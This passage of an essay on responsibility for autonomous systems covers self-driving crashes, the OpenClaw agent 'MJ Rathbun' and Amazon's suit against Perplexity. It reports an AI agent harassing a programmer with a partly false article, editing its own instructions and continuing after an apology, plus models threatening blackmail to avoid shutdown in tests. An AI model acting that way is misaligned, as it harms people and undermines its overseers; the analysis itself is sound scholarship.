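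We can first trace the crash to McGee, who knew that he had to watch for stop signs. But he also testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, so he did not fully understand what it could do. A federal regulator later concluded that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla understood its product far better than McGee did, and it had data on how he was using it. If List is right that a company can be a responsible agent, we can also trace the crash to Tesla itself. Otherwise, we would have to identify the employees who decided that a driver with 23 lockouts could keep using Autopilot.

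The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for dividing blame afterwards. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber removed the delay, kept the record of an object's movements when the classification changed, and programmed the software to account for people crossing anywhere. These changes improved tracking. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit Herzberg. Uber also put a second employee back in each car, improved the training, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures made it clearer who was in charge and harder for a supervisor to say she did not know that a driver was looking away.

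### Can someone who only watches be in control?

Blame requires knowledge and control. Vasquez could have known what might happen. It is harder to say whether she had control, because her job was to sit still for hours and be ready to react within seconds to something that almost never happened. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in a law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

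Research reviewed by the NTSB suggests that people are very bad at supervising reliable machines. In studies of air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and in investigations of real accidents, people gradually stopped watching the machines closely. They were worse at noticing failures when failures were rare. An unreliable car would therefore have kept Vasquez more alert than a fairly good one did. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

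The usual reply is that she accepted the task. Uber trained her, paid her to watch the road and forbade her to use a phone while driving. A lifeguard at a quiet pool also watches for long stretches when nothing happens. If a child drowns while she is reading a novel, we don't excuse her on the grounds that the pool is usually safe. She took the job knowing it would be dull, and the parents relied on her.

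This reply works well against the excuse that Vasquez could not have reacted in time. She had too little time only because she had looked down. Similarly, we hold a drunk driver responsible even if he may be unable to steer properly by the time he reaches the bend, because he could have refused the drink. Nothing forced Vasquez to look at a phone, and her attention did more than wander, since she looked at it about once every eight seconds in the last three minutes.

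But accepting a task does not make someone able to do it. If a lifeguard's employer makes her watch the pool alone for ten hours, and she misses a child through exhaustion while looking straight at the water, her signed contract does not settle who is responsible, because the employer should have known that nobody could stay alert that long. The same would be true of a safety driver who kept her eyes on the road all evening but whose mind had drifted when Herzberg appeared. Vasquez is responsible for looking away because she accepted the task, but her acceptance does not excuse Uber for giving one person a job that people are known to do badly and then rarely checking whether she was doing it.

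McGee's acceptance was weaker than hers in one way. He had received no special training and had agreed to stay alert mainly by using a feature that displayed a message telling him to. But he was driving his own car, he had chosen to exceed Autopilot's speed limit, and he had been locked out repeatedly for not paying enough attention. The people who were hit had accepted nothing. Even if a driver and a company agree that the driver will bear the responsibility, it is hard to see why that agreement should bind Benavides Leon's parents.

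### Who is the driver when nobody is driving?

Some cars now carry passengers without a human driver, so the law cannot simply hold the person behind the wheel responsible. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

Under California's vehicle code, the operator of such a car is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the driving technology to engage. This is clear when an owner sends her car off to park itself. It is less clear for a taxi, where a passenger presses a button to start the ride but a company runs the service. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, if a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer,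 which has to report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars prove unsafe.

The United Kingdom has gone further in changing the driver's legal role. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Both cars that crashed needed constant supervision, so neither would qualify, and Vasquez and McGee would still count as drivers in Britain.

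Once a car is authorised and driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She remains responsible for other things, including insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. If the car signals her to take over, it has to give her enough time, and after that she is responsible for the driving again. This partly solves the problem of the person who only watches, because the law no longer requires her to watch, though she must still notice the signal and be fit to respond.

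The company that obtained the authorisation, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", answers for how the car drives. A regulator can fine it, order it to change the software or withdraw the authorisation. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Victims do not have to establish which of these parties was at fault, because under a 2018 Act the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

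## The software agent that attacked a programmer: who answers for an act nobody ordered

Once Britain's new rules are in force, every self-driving car there will have a company that answers for its driving and an insurer that pays its victims. A software agent needs neither, and anyone with a computer can set one up and leave it running. In February 2026 one such agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The man who set it up says he didn't ask for the attack or read it before it was published.

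### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Outsiders can propose changes to the code, and the volunteers check them. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they had made a rule that any new code needed a human who could show that they understood it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes what happened when he applied the rule to an account called MJ Rathbun.

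MJ Rathbun was an agent built with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer and the internet and lets it work unattended. It had proposed a small change to make Matplotlib run faster. Shambaugh explained in a second post that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from, and had spent longer writing up the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent fixing it himself. He closed the agent's request on 10 February. The volunteers later decided that the gain was too unreliable to justify the change, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

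The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. According to the article, he felt threatened by AI, had acted out of insecurity and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of the details were false. In a second article, the agent listed what it had learned, including that research can be a weapon and that one should fight back.

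About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side. Most came from places that linked directly to the agent's blog and whose readers had not seen his account or the original exchange.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his statement. He called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He ran it on an isolated virtual machine, gave it its own accounts, and had it schedule its own work: checking for mentions of itself, finding projects, writing code and submitting it. He also switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. His messages to it were mostly short, such as "What code did you fix?" and "Respond how you want."

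He says that when the agent told him about the criticism, he replied that it should act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh "if this 'experiment' personally harmed you". But he had left the agent running for six days after the article appeared, and The Decoder could not find out why. Shambaugh asked him to shut it down, and its account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, is no longer active. The agent had also apologised in its own name, then kept submitting code to other projects.

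### The personality file

Each OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md, a page in ordinary English that describes the model's character. The standard version includes the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." MJ Rathbun's operator published the version that agent had been using, which described it as important and as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not let anybody intimidate it. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

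Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to ignore its safety training usually use elaborate role-play or strange strings of characters, and this file contained neither. It asked the agent to be resourceful and speak its mind, as many employers ask of their staff, though it also called the agent a god.

It is not clear who wrote all of the agent's personality file. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file, and the standard version encourages it to. The operator said he could not tell which model had added or changed the lines about free speech and not standing down. He suspected that the file had gradually changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a website where agents post messages to one another. If he is right, the agent itself added or changed some of the instructions that led to the attack.

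### How far it acted alone

With a reader's help, Shambaugh collected the times of everything the account had done on GitHub that week. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours in. A person couldn't have kept that up, so software was clearly running the account. But the record would look much the same if someone had sent the agent a single angry instruction during the eighth hour, so it doesn't show whether a person prompted the article.

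Shambaugh set out two possibilities. Someone might have told the agent to write the article, or told it in advance to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. Or the agent might have started from a harmless description of itself as a helpful, opinionated coder and treated the rejection as an attack on that role. In his first post, he judged it "more than likely" that no human had told the agent to do it, and he believed the operator's statement when he read it.

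The operator had an obvious motive to deny ordering the attack. But if he were inventing an innocent story, he probably would not have published a file with instructions for his agent not to stand down. His account also fits the way people use OpenClaw, since many start an agent and come back days later to see what it has done. So it is reasonable to assume that nobody ordered the article, although nobody has proved it.

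Whether a person ordered the attack matters for blame, though Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less in general than people suppose. Either a person ordered it, and harassing strangers has become easy and hard to trace, or nobody did, and software attacked a man because he obstructed it. He is right that both possibilities are alarming. But an operator who had ordered the article would be fully to blame, since he would have used the program to attack Shambaugh as he might have used a hired writer. The philosophical difficulty arises only if the operator did not order it.

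### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this difficulty in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). We usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience weaken this control, since their programmers no longer specify each step and the machine's behaviour depends on what it encounters after release. He thought it would be unjust to blame programmers for behaviour they could not predict even in principle. We would then have to stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

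Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it malfunctioned or failed to recognize the surrender. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime.

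Sparrow considers whom we could charge instead. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose badly, and an autonomous system is meant to make choices that its programmers did not make for it. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out, but if it really picks its own targets, he controls its choices no more than parents control their grown children. Sparrow thinks punishing the aircraft makes no sense either, because only something that can suffer can be punished. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so it would be wrong to use such weapons.

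Put generally, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have known that it might happen.
2. Some machines act in ways that the people who make and use them can neither control nor predict.
3. So those people do not deserve blame for what such a machine does.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either.
5. So nobody deserves blame, even if a human being who did the same thing would.

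The argument seems to fit MJ Rathbun well. The operator may never have heard of Shambaugh, did not know the article was coming, and had an agent whose file included an instruction not to be an asshole. He could say that he did not choose this attack, just as Sparrow's officer did not choose to bomb the prisoners.

The companies that made the models knew even less. They had trained the models for millions of users, and because the operator switched between models, no company could see everything the agent was doing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, a public record of the case, lists the model as unknown. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked for it on their websites. If one of the big companies' models did write it, the company might be at fault for safeguards that worked in a chat window and failed in an agent. But we would have to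 know which company, and if the operator ran an open model on their own machine, its makers could not have stepped in.

The developers of OpenClaw supplied the invitation to "become someone". *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that their licence disclaims liability. But a licence binds only the people who accept it, and Shambaugh had not accepted it. Still, the developers knew no more than the model makers about what this particular agent would do.

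### What the operator could have known

The second premise is true only in the sense that the operator could not have predicted that his agent would attack Scott Shambaugh on 11 February. As with the strange dog in the playground, blame depends on whether he should have known that an agent like his might do this kind of harm, and whether he could easily have prevented it. It doesn't require him to have been able to predict the exact attack.

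The agent's operator had some warning. Even without research, he could have seen that a program with a blog, an instruction not to back down and permission to decide how to answer people might sooner or later publish something nasty about one of them. In tests that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published the year before, models threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and very unlikely to occur in practice, so an amateur might have thought them irrelevant.

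American lawyers have a rough formula for carelessness, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Here the precaution was to have the agent wait for approval before publishing anything about a named person. The operator might reply that this would have ruined the experiment, since he wanted to see what the agent could do alone. But he wanted to find out whether it could contribute code. Volunteers such as Shambaugh were already checking the code, whereas nobody was checking the blog. Reading a few drafts a week would have cost him very little, so even a small chance of seriously damaging a stranger's reputation was enough to make it careless not to.

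Nguyen and colleagues say that the whole sequence, from the proposed code to the published attack, happened faster than any human overseer could intervene. That is true of someone monitoring events as they happen, as Vasquez was supposed to do in the Uber car. It isn't true if the program has to wait for permission before publishing, and a blog post can be delayed for days, unlike a decision to brake for a pedestrian.

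The operator therefore seems to be at fault for what he did before the article appeared, and more clearly for how he responded afterwards. Once he learned of the criticism, he no longer needed to predict anything. He could have stopped the agent, taken down the article and told Shambaugh who was behind it. Instead he mildly reprimanded the agent and let it continue for most of a week.

A defender of the gap can accept all this and still object that blaming the operator for carelessness leaves out the article's spite. If a human rival had written it, we would blame her for the spite, which is a worse fault than carelessness. John Danaher, a philosopher of law, has argued that robots may cause a "retribution gap" of this sort, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves as much punishment as they want to give.

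But if nobody felt any spite, nobody can be blamed for it. When a falling branch breaks a man's arm, there is no attacker to blame, even though the same blow from a person would have been a crime. He may still have a complaint against a landowner who ignored a rotten tree. Shambaugh is in a similar position if the agent had no ill will towards him. If it did, the missing blame would belong to the agent, and the fourth premise would be false.

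Future operators will find it harder to say they didn't know agents could behave this way. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that another agent, which had been adding articles to Wikipedia, wrote several angry blog posts after volunteer editors banned it.

### Holding someone to account

In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. He thinks the argument for a gap relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Following the philosopher David Shoemaker, he distinguishes several things we may do when we hold someone responsible: take an act as an expression of her character, ask her to justify it, or impose some penalty or correction. We can do some of these without the others, as when we correct a small child without expecting her to justify herself. Tigard thinks we can extend some of these practices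 to machines.

Much of this happened in February. Readers criticised the article, Shambaugh asked for an explanation, and the operator gave one, apologised and told the agent to behave better. Nobody needed a new theory of responsibility to do this. But telling an agent to be more professional is more like adjusting a machine than blaming somebody. Those who believe in a responsibility gap never denied that we could adjust machines, so Tigard's point about the operator answers them, but the point about correcting the agent does not.

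The process also depended on the operator's cooperation. He came forward when it suited him and remained anonymous. Nguyen and colleagues define accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain his conduct to others who can question him, judge him and impose consequences. By that definition, nobody has held the operator fully to account. He has explained himself, but he has not had to answer further questions, and a court cannot fine him without knowing who he is.

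They go further and argue that accountability is impossible in some arrangements, which they call "constitutive unaccountability". They used published research and interviews with 27 professionals to draw up 20 questions for detecting it. When they applied the questions to OpenClaw, they found 17 of the 20 conditions that the questions test for. One was that the agent was the only visible actor. It had accounts on GitHub and X, a blog and a human-sounding name, while the operator stayed hidden.

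This describes the problem well, though the human name probably mattered less than they suggest. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the proposed code was clearly written by an AI, and noticed that the account's profile had the crab, prawn and lobster emoji, which OpenClaw agents often use. The attack included a complaint that Shambaugh would not accept code from AI agents. Readers could therefore easily tell that an AI had written it, but not whose AI it was.

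Nguyen and colleagues grant that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. GitHub could require every agent's account to name a person or company, and keep the name private unless somebody complained. Shambaugh wants rules of this kind, which would let victims trace an agent to its owner and hold the owner liable. People who run open models on their own computers could evade the rules, but they would still be responsible for what their agents did, just as a driver with false number plates is still responsible for a crash.

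### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio, whose conditions for human control we discussed in connection with the two car crashes, and Giulio Mecacci think people have treated several problems as one. In "Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" (2021), they separate these problems because a remedy for one may not help with another.

Matthias and Sparrow had in mind the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame. Little of that gap remains in this case, because the operator was careless and deserves blame for it.

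The *moral accountability gap* appears when people cannot explain what happened through a machine they were using, and it is wider here. Shambaugh might reasonably want to know why the agent attacked his character instead of asking him to reconsider. The operator could not tell him, and did not even know which model had written some of the agent's instructions. Better records would help with this in a way that more blame would not. If the software had logged each change to the personality file, the operator could have said when the agent first read the instruction not to stand down and where that instruction came from.

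The *public accountability gap* arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens because a machine had a part in them. It hardly applies to a private experiment, but it would apply if a city council let a similar agent answer complaints and the agent published an attack on a resident.

Finally, the *active responsibility gap* is a lack of people who are able to prevent harm and see it as their job. The operator seems to have seen himself as a spectator. His statement ends with a message to the agent: "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out". If he had expected to answer for the agent, he might have read its blog. OpenClaw's developers could encourage users to take responsibility by making agents ask for approval before they publish anything, unless the user deliberately turns the feature off.

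Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope to reduce all four gaps by designing systems that remain under meaningful human control. This is sound advice for a carmaker or a hospital, but it helps less with a man who wanted to see what would happen if he exercised almost no control, unless the software makes that hard to do.

### Gaps that may be worth having

In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), Danaher questions the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that a responsibility gap would be bad. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, so whoever chooses has to live with having done something terrible, and others may blame her for it. Danaher argues that letting a machine make some of these choices could spare people that burden, and that a responsibility gap might then be worth accepting.

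A doctor has one donor kidney and two patients who will probably die without it. If she chooses between them herself, she may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient she passed over may hate her. If a ranking program like Eurotransplant's chooses instead, somebody still has to answer for the rules, but perhaps nobody needs to feel that he personally condemned that patient.

Danaher does not claim that every responsibility gap is welcome, and there is little reason to welcome this one. Nobody faced a tragic choice about whether to insult Shambaugh. The operator saved himself some trouble by leaving his agent alone, and Shambaugh suffered for it. If such gaps are ever acceptable, it should be because the people they might harm also benefit from them, or at least had a say in accepting them.

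### Could the agent deserve blame?

The fourth premise still needs a defence, because one could argue that the agent is to blame. It researched, wrote and published the article, and it behaved much as a vindictive person would, whether or not it had intentions in the full sense. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable as the source of the harm, but they do not think accountability alone makes something a fit target for blame.

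Many philosophers hold that a person is open to blame only if she can recognise moral reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version of this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require that she show an intelligible pattern in what she counts as a reason, and that in some circumstances a good enough reason would lead her to act differently. If she had to act on moral reasons every time, nobody could be blamed for anything.

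MJ Rathbun's article was full of moral language, including complaints of prejudice and discrimination and an appeal for code to be judged on its merits. But as Hattiangadi argued, fluent talk is weak evidence of what a model cares about. Programmers have also written many angry posts of this kind that a model could learn from. The agent ignored the best moral reason on the other side, that Shambaugh had kept the task for a beginner. A person with a sense of fairness might have disagreed with him but would have had to consider that reason.

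Researchers could test the agent's sensitivity to moral reasons much as Kenton and colleagues tested the mouse, by running the same agent many times and varying the story. In some runs the volunteer would reject the code out of laziness, in others to give a student a chance. He might also mention that an earlier online attack had made him ill. If the agent attacked only the lazy volunteer, even when the wording changed, that would be some evidence that it responded to moral reasons. If it attacked all of them until its file included an instruction to be polite, then it was responding to the instruction. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on MJ Rathbun, and its changing models would make the result hard to interpret.

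Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, connect moral reasons with autonomy, understood as self-government. Drawing on duty-based ethics, they argue that ethics constrains autonomy from within and is not imposed by others. On this view, an agent that ran for 59 hours and attacked whoever stood in its way had too little autonomy rather than too much, because it lacked the grasp of reasons that self-government involves. That lack would also make it a poor candidate for blame.

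### Consciousness and the point of punishment

Others think the agent could not understand moral reasons unless it was conscious. Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral Zombies" (2021) that one has to know what pain is like to understand what is wrong with inflicting it. An algorithm that feels nothing can sort actions into "harmful" and "harmless", but in her view it does not understand why harm matters. If she is right, the agent might have described Shambaugh's likely distress accurately without understanding why it was a reason to stop.

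This is persuasive for cruelty, but the requirement may be too strict for other wrongs. A man who has never felt envy can still see that it is wrong to take credit for a colleague's work. List's theory raises another doubt, because under it a company can be responsible, though it presumably has no experiences of its own. Véliz could reply, as we did to List, that a company understands such things only through its people. Nobody knows how to tell whether a language model is conscious, so anyone who accepts Véliz's argument should at least be very hesitant to blame one.

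Consciousness matters more obviously for punishment. If we punish people because they deserve to suffer, there is no point in punishing something that cannot suffer. If we punish to prevent further harm, suffering matters less, but the threat of a penalty must still affect what the agent does. Shambaugh doubts it would, since anyone can edit an agent like this or copy it without limit. Deleting one copy would not deter the rest unless they could learn of it and wanted to avoid the same fate.

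In a comment on GitHub, the agent argued that an operator is not like a boss, because a boss can warn, retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions. This is factually wrong, because the operator could have cut off the agent's access to the blog, switched it to another model or turned it off. These measures would have worked whether or not the agent minded, which is a good reason to call them repairs rather than punishments.

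The agent also argued in its comment that a boss who tells an employee "don't do that again" after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. This is backwards, because a boss who gave no warning until the damage was done is usually more to blame. The comment was confused in other ways, such as the agent's claim to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment.

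### Resentment and management

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson began his account of blame with how we feel about one another, rather than with what makes people responsible. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show us. Strawson called being open to such feelings the participant attitude.

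We can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing somebody as a problem to manage, treat or train. We tend to do this with very young children and people with severe delusions. We may be afraid of them or fond of them, but we don't resent their actions as we would an ordinary adult's. Strawson thought we could negotiate with someone towards whom our attitude was wholly objective, but not really reason with him.

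Shambaugh moved towards the objective attitude quite quickly. He found young AI agents getting angry "almost endearing", though he also thought terror was the appropriate response. He later wrote that because he knew the author was an AI, he did not have to fear that an obsessive human might come and hurt him. If a human stranger had written the article, he would have had to wonder what the stranger felt about him and might do next. Instead, he mainly wanted to know how the agent worked and who had set it running.

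The commenters who took the agent's side were closer to the participant attitude, since they treated it as someone with a grievance. On one reading of Strawson, responsibility consists in nothing more than our practice of holding one another responsible. If most people in twenty years respond to agents in this way and resent them when they are rude, the agents would then be responsible on that reading. This makes responsibility too easy to acquire. The comments in February depended largely on which blog people had come across first, the agent's or Shambaugh's, although the agent's capacities were the same in both cases.

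On a better reading of Strawson's theory, resentment assumes that the other party showed ill will, so it is mistaken if there was none. Whether resentment is justified then depends on what the agent is like, and present evidence gives little reason to think that MJ Rathbun bore Shambaugh any ill will. It produced the sort of article that a resentful person writes, which justifies turning it off but not resenting it. The fourth premise therefore still stands, at least for an agent like this one. The argument for a gap fails at its second premise, because the operator could have known enough to be at fault.

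### What the apology was worth

In a good apology, the wrongdoer admits the wrong, expresses regret, and commits to doing better. A human reporter made such an apology in the same affair, after the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter took responsibility, and the site withdrew the article. Shambaugh thought this was how things should work, because the site needed its readers' trust and the readers knew whom to be angry with.

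The agent's apology had some practical value. Anyone who came across the blog could see that even its author no longer stood by the attack, which may have helped Shambaugh. But the apology was weak evidence of regret. A model can write a contrite post as easily as an indignant one, and this agent had just received a lot of criticism and perhaps an instruction to be more professional. Its later comment about bosses and employees does not read as though it had taken the matter to heart.

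The operator kept switching models, so one company's model may have written the article attacking the programmer, and another company's model may have apologised for it after reading the files the first had left. The apology could still mean something. A new chief executive can apologise for what a company did under her predecessor, because she can commit the company to paying compensation and changing its rules.

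The agent's closest equivalent to such rules was its personality file, which later sessions would read regardless of which model was running. A line in that file forbidding the agent to write about named people would have been more useful than any expression of remorse. Either the agent or the operator could have added one.

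## The shopping assistant on Amazon: whose act it is in law

MJ Rathbun's operator says he never asked for the article, but a person who shops with Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, tells its assistant what she wants. If she asks for a kettle under $40, the assistant looks for one on Amazon and can buy it through her account. Amazon objects to such visits. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, not its own customers, accusing the company of getting into its computers without permission. The courts therefore had to decide who enters Amazon when the assistant shops there.

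### How Comet shops

The appeals court took its account of the technology largely from EFF, a civil liberties group that supported Perplexity. According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), Comet has three parts. An ordinary browser on the customer's computer requests pages from Amazon and displays them. A feature called the Assistant runs inside that browser. The AI systems that determine the next step run on Perplexity's servers.

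When the customer asks for a kettle, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request. The servers send back an instruction, such as to type "kettle" into the search box. The Assistant carries it out, the browser fetches the next page, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is ordered.

Her password stays on her own computer. When she logged in, Amazon gave her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her, and the browser sends it back with every page request. Amazon's computers therefore receive requests from her machine, with her cookie, whether she or the Assistant chooses what to click.

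Amazon wanted the "user-agent string", the line of text with which a browser normally identifies itself, to show when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes Perplexity's decision not to do this as the core of the dispute, since the label would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon tried to block it anyway on 19 August 2025. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got round the barrier, according to the complaint summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

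### Two rulings on one word

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law of 1986 against hacking. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Breaking this law is a crime, and a company that has lost at least $5,000 in a year as a result can also sue. It therefore matters whether the customer or Perplexity accesses the customer's account, because the customer has permission to be there and Amazon has plainly told Perplexity to stay out.

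On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity enters them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her. She followed a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that collected people's data from Facebook with their consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a website may shut out a third party even when users have shared their passwords with it. The judges in 2016 compared Power to a man who brings a shotgun to a bank, which can turn him away even though a friend has lent him the key to a safe-deposit box there.

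Judge Chesney considered the question close, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to Stockopedia, he said that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

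On 4 August the appeals court rejected that analogy and vacated the order. It found that only the customer's browser, not Perplexity, communicates with Amazon's servers. It then considered whether Perplexity uses the Assistant to access those servers. The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that accessing a computer means entering it or some part of it. In the appeals court's view, Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The customer enters them, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

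| | District court, March 2026 | Ninth Circuit, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses the account | Perplexity, through Comet | The customer, with the Assistant's help |
| Effect of the customer's permission | Not enough without Amazon's | Not decided, since Perplexity does not access the account |
| The Power Ventures decision | Settles the matter | Mostly about authorisation, not about who accesses |
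| Public interest | Favours Amazon | Favours Perplexity |
| Result | Order against Perplexity | Order vacated, case sent back |

The appeals court also considered that the same words define a crime, and judges resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon's computers illegally, customers who asked it to do so might be guilty of helping, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who use a browser to shop. A similar claim under Californian law failed because that law, too, applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

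The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

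Later that month Amazon went back to court, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals judges something that "its own servers contradicted" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence against that finding would reopen the case.

### A tool in whose hands?

Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the one who acted, but leaves two candidates, the customer and Perplexity. The definition of "whoever" that the court cited covers companies as well as individuals, so either could have used the tool to gain access. The court observed that the Assistant depends on directions from both, and chose between them mainly by looking at which machine communicates with which.

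That is weaker evidence than it seems. Criminals sometimes plant a program on a man's computer that waits until he logs in to his bank and then moves his money. Their server receives pictures of his screen and sends the program instructions, but only his computer contacts the bank. The machines are arranged much as they are in Comet, yet nobody would say that the victim had emptied his own account. Comet's customer, by contrast, asked for the kettle, so her request must matter at least as much as the arrangement of the machines.

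An older dispute concerned a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision offered its customers, which ran on equipment in the company's buildings. A court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, uses the case to show students how hard it can be to say who does what online.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that many assistants already run on their provider's computers. If location decided whose act it was, the same request for the same kettle could be the customer's act in one product and the provider's in another. The appeals court, however, left open whether a provider with enough control over an assistant might itself count as entering the website.

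Wu would instead ask whose task the assistant is carrying out. While it does what the customer asked, its provider should share her right to use Amazon's site. The provider should lose that right if it uses the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting Amazon's prices for a database.

This is a better test, because it distinguishes Comet from the bank thieves and does not depend on where a server is. It will be hard to apply when a purchase benefits both the customer and the assistant's provider. Suppose an assistant favours kettles whose makers pay its provider a commission, and it buys the customer one for under $40, as requested. Wu's exception covers conduct beyond what the customer's request requires, but the request required buying some kettle, and this one meets its terms. Amazon would also have trouble proving its case, since it sees the visit but not the customer's instruction,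 though Wu thinks that Amazon's server records and the evidence parties must disclose in a lawsuit would usually be enough.

### Employees follow instructions too

The court stressed, in Perplexity's favour, that the Assistant works at the customer's direction. But following instructions cannot be what makes something a tool, because employees follow instructions too. Suppose a café owner sends her employee Tom to collect flour from a wholesaler that has banned him. Even though he does exactly as she asked, he is the one who walks in, and the wholesaler can sue him for trespass.

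American agency law, the body of rules about people who act on behalf of others, makes the distinction differently. A standard summary that Wu quotes calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. Tom can do both, and he can also refuse to go. If he goes, he may have to pay damages himself.

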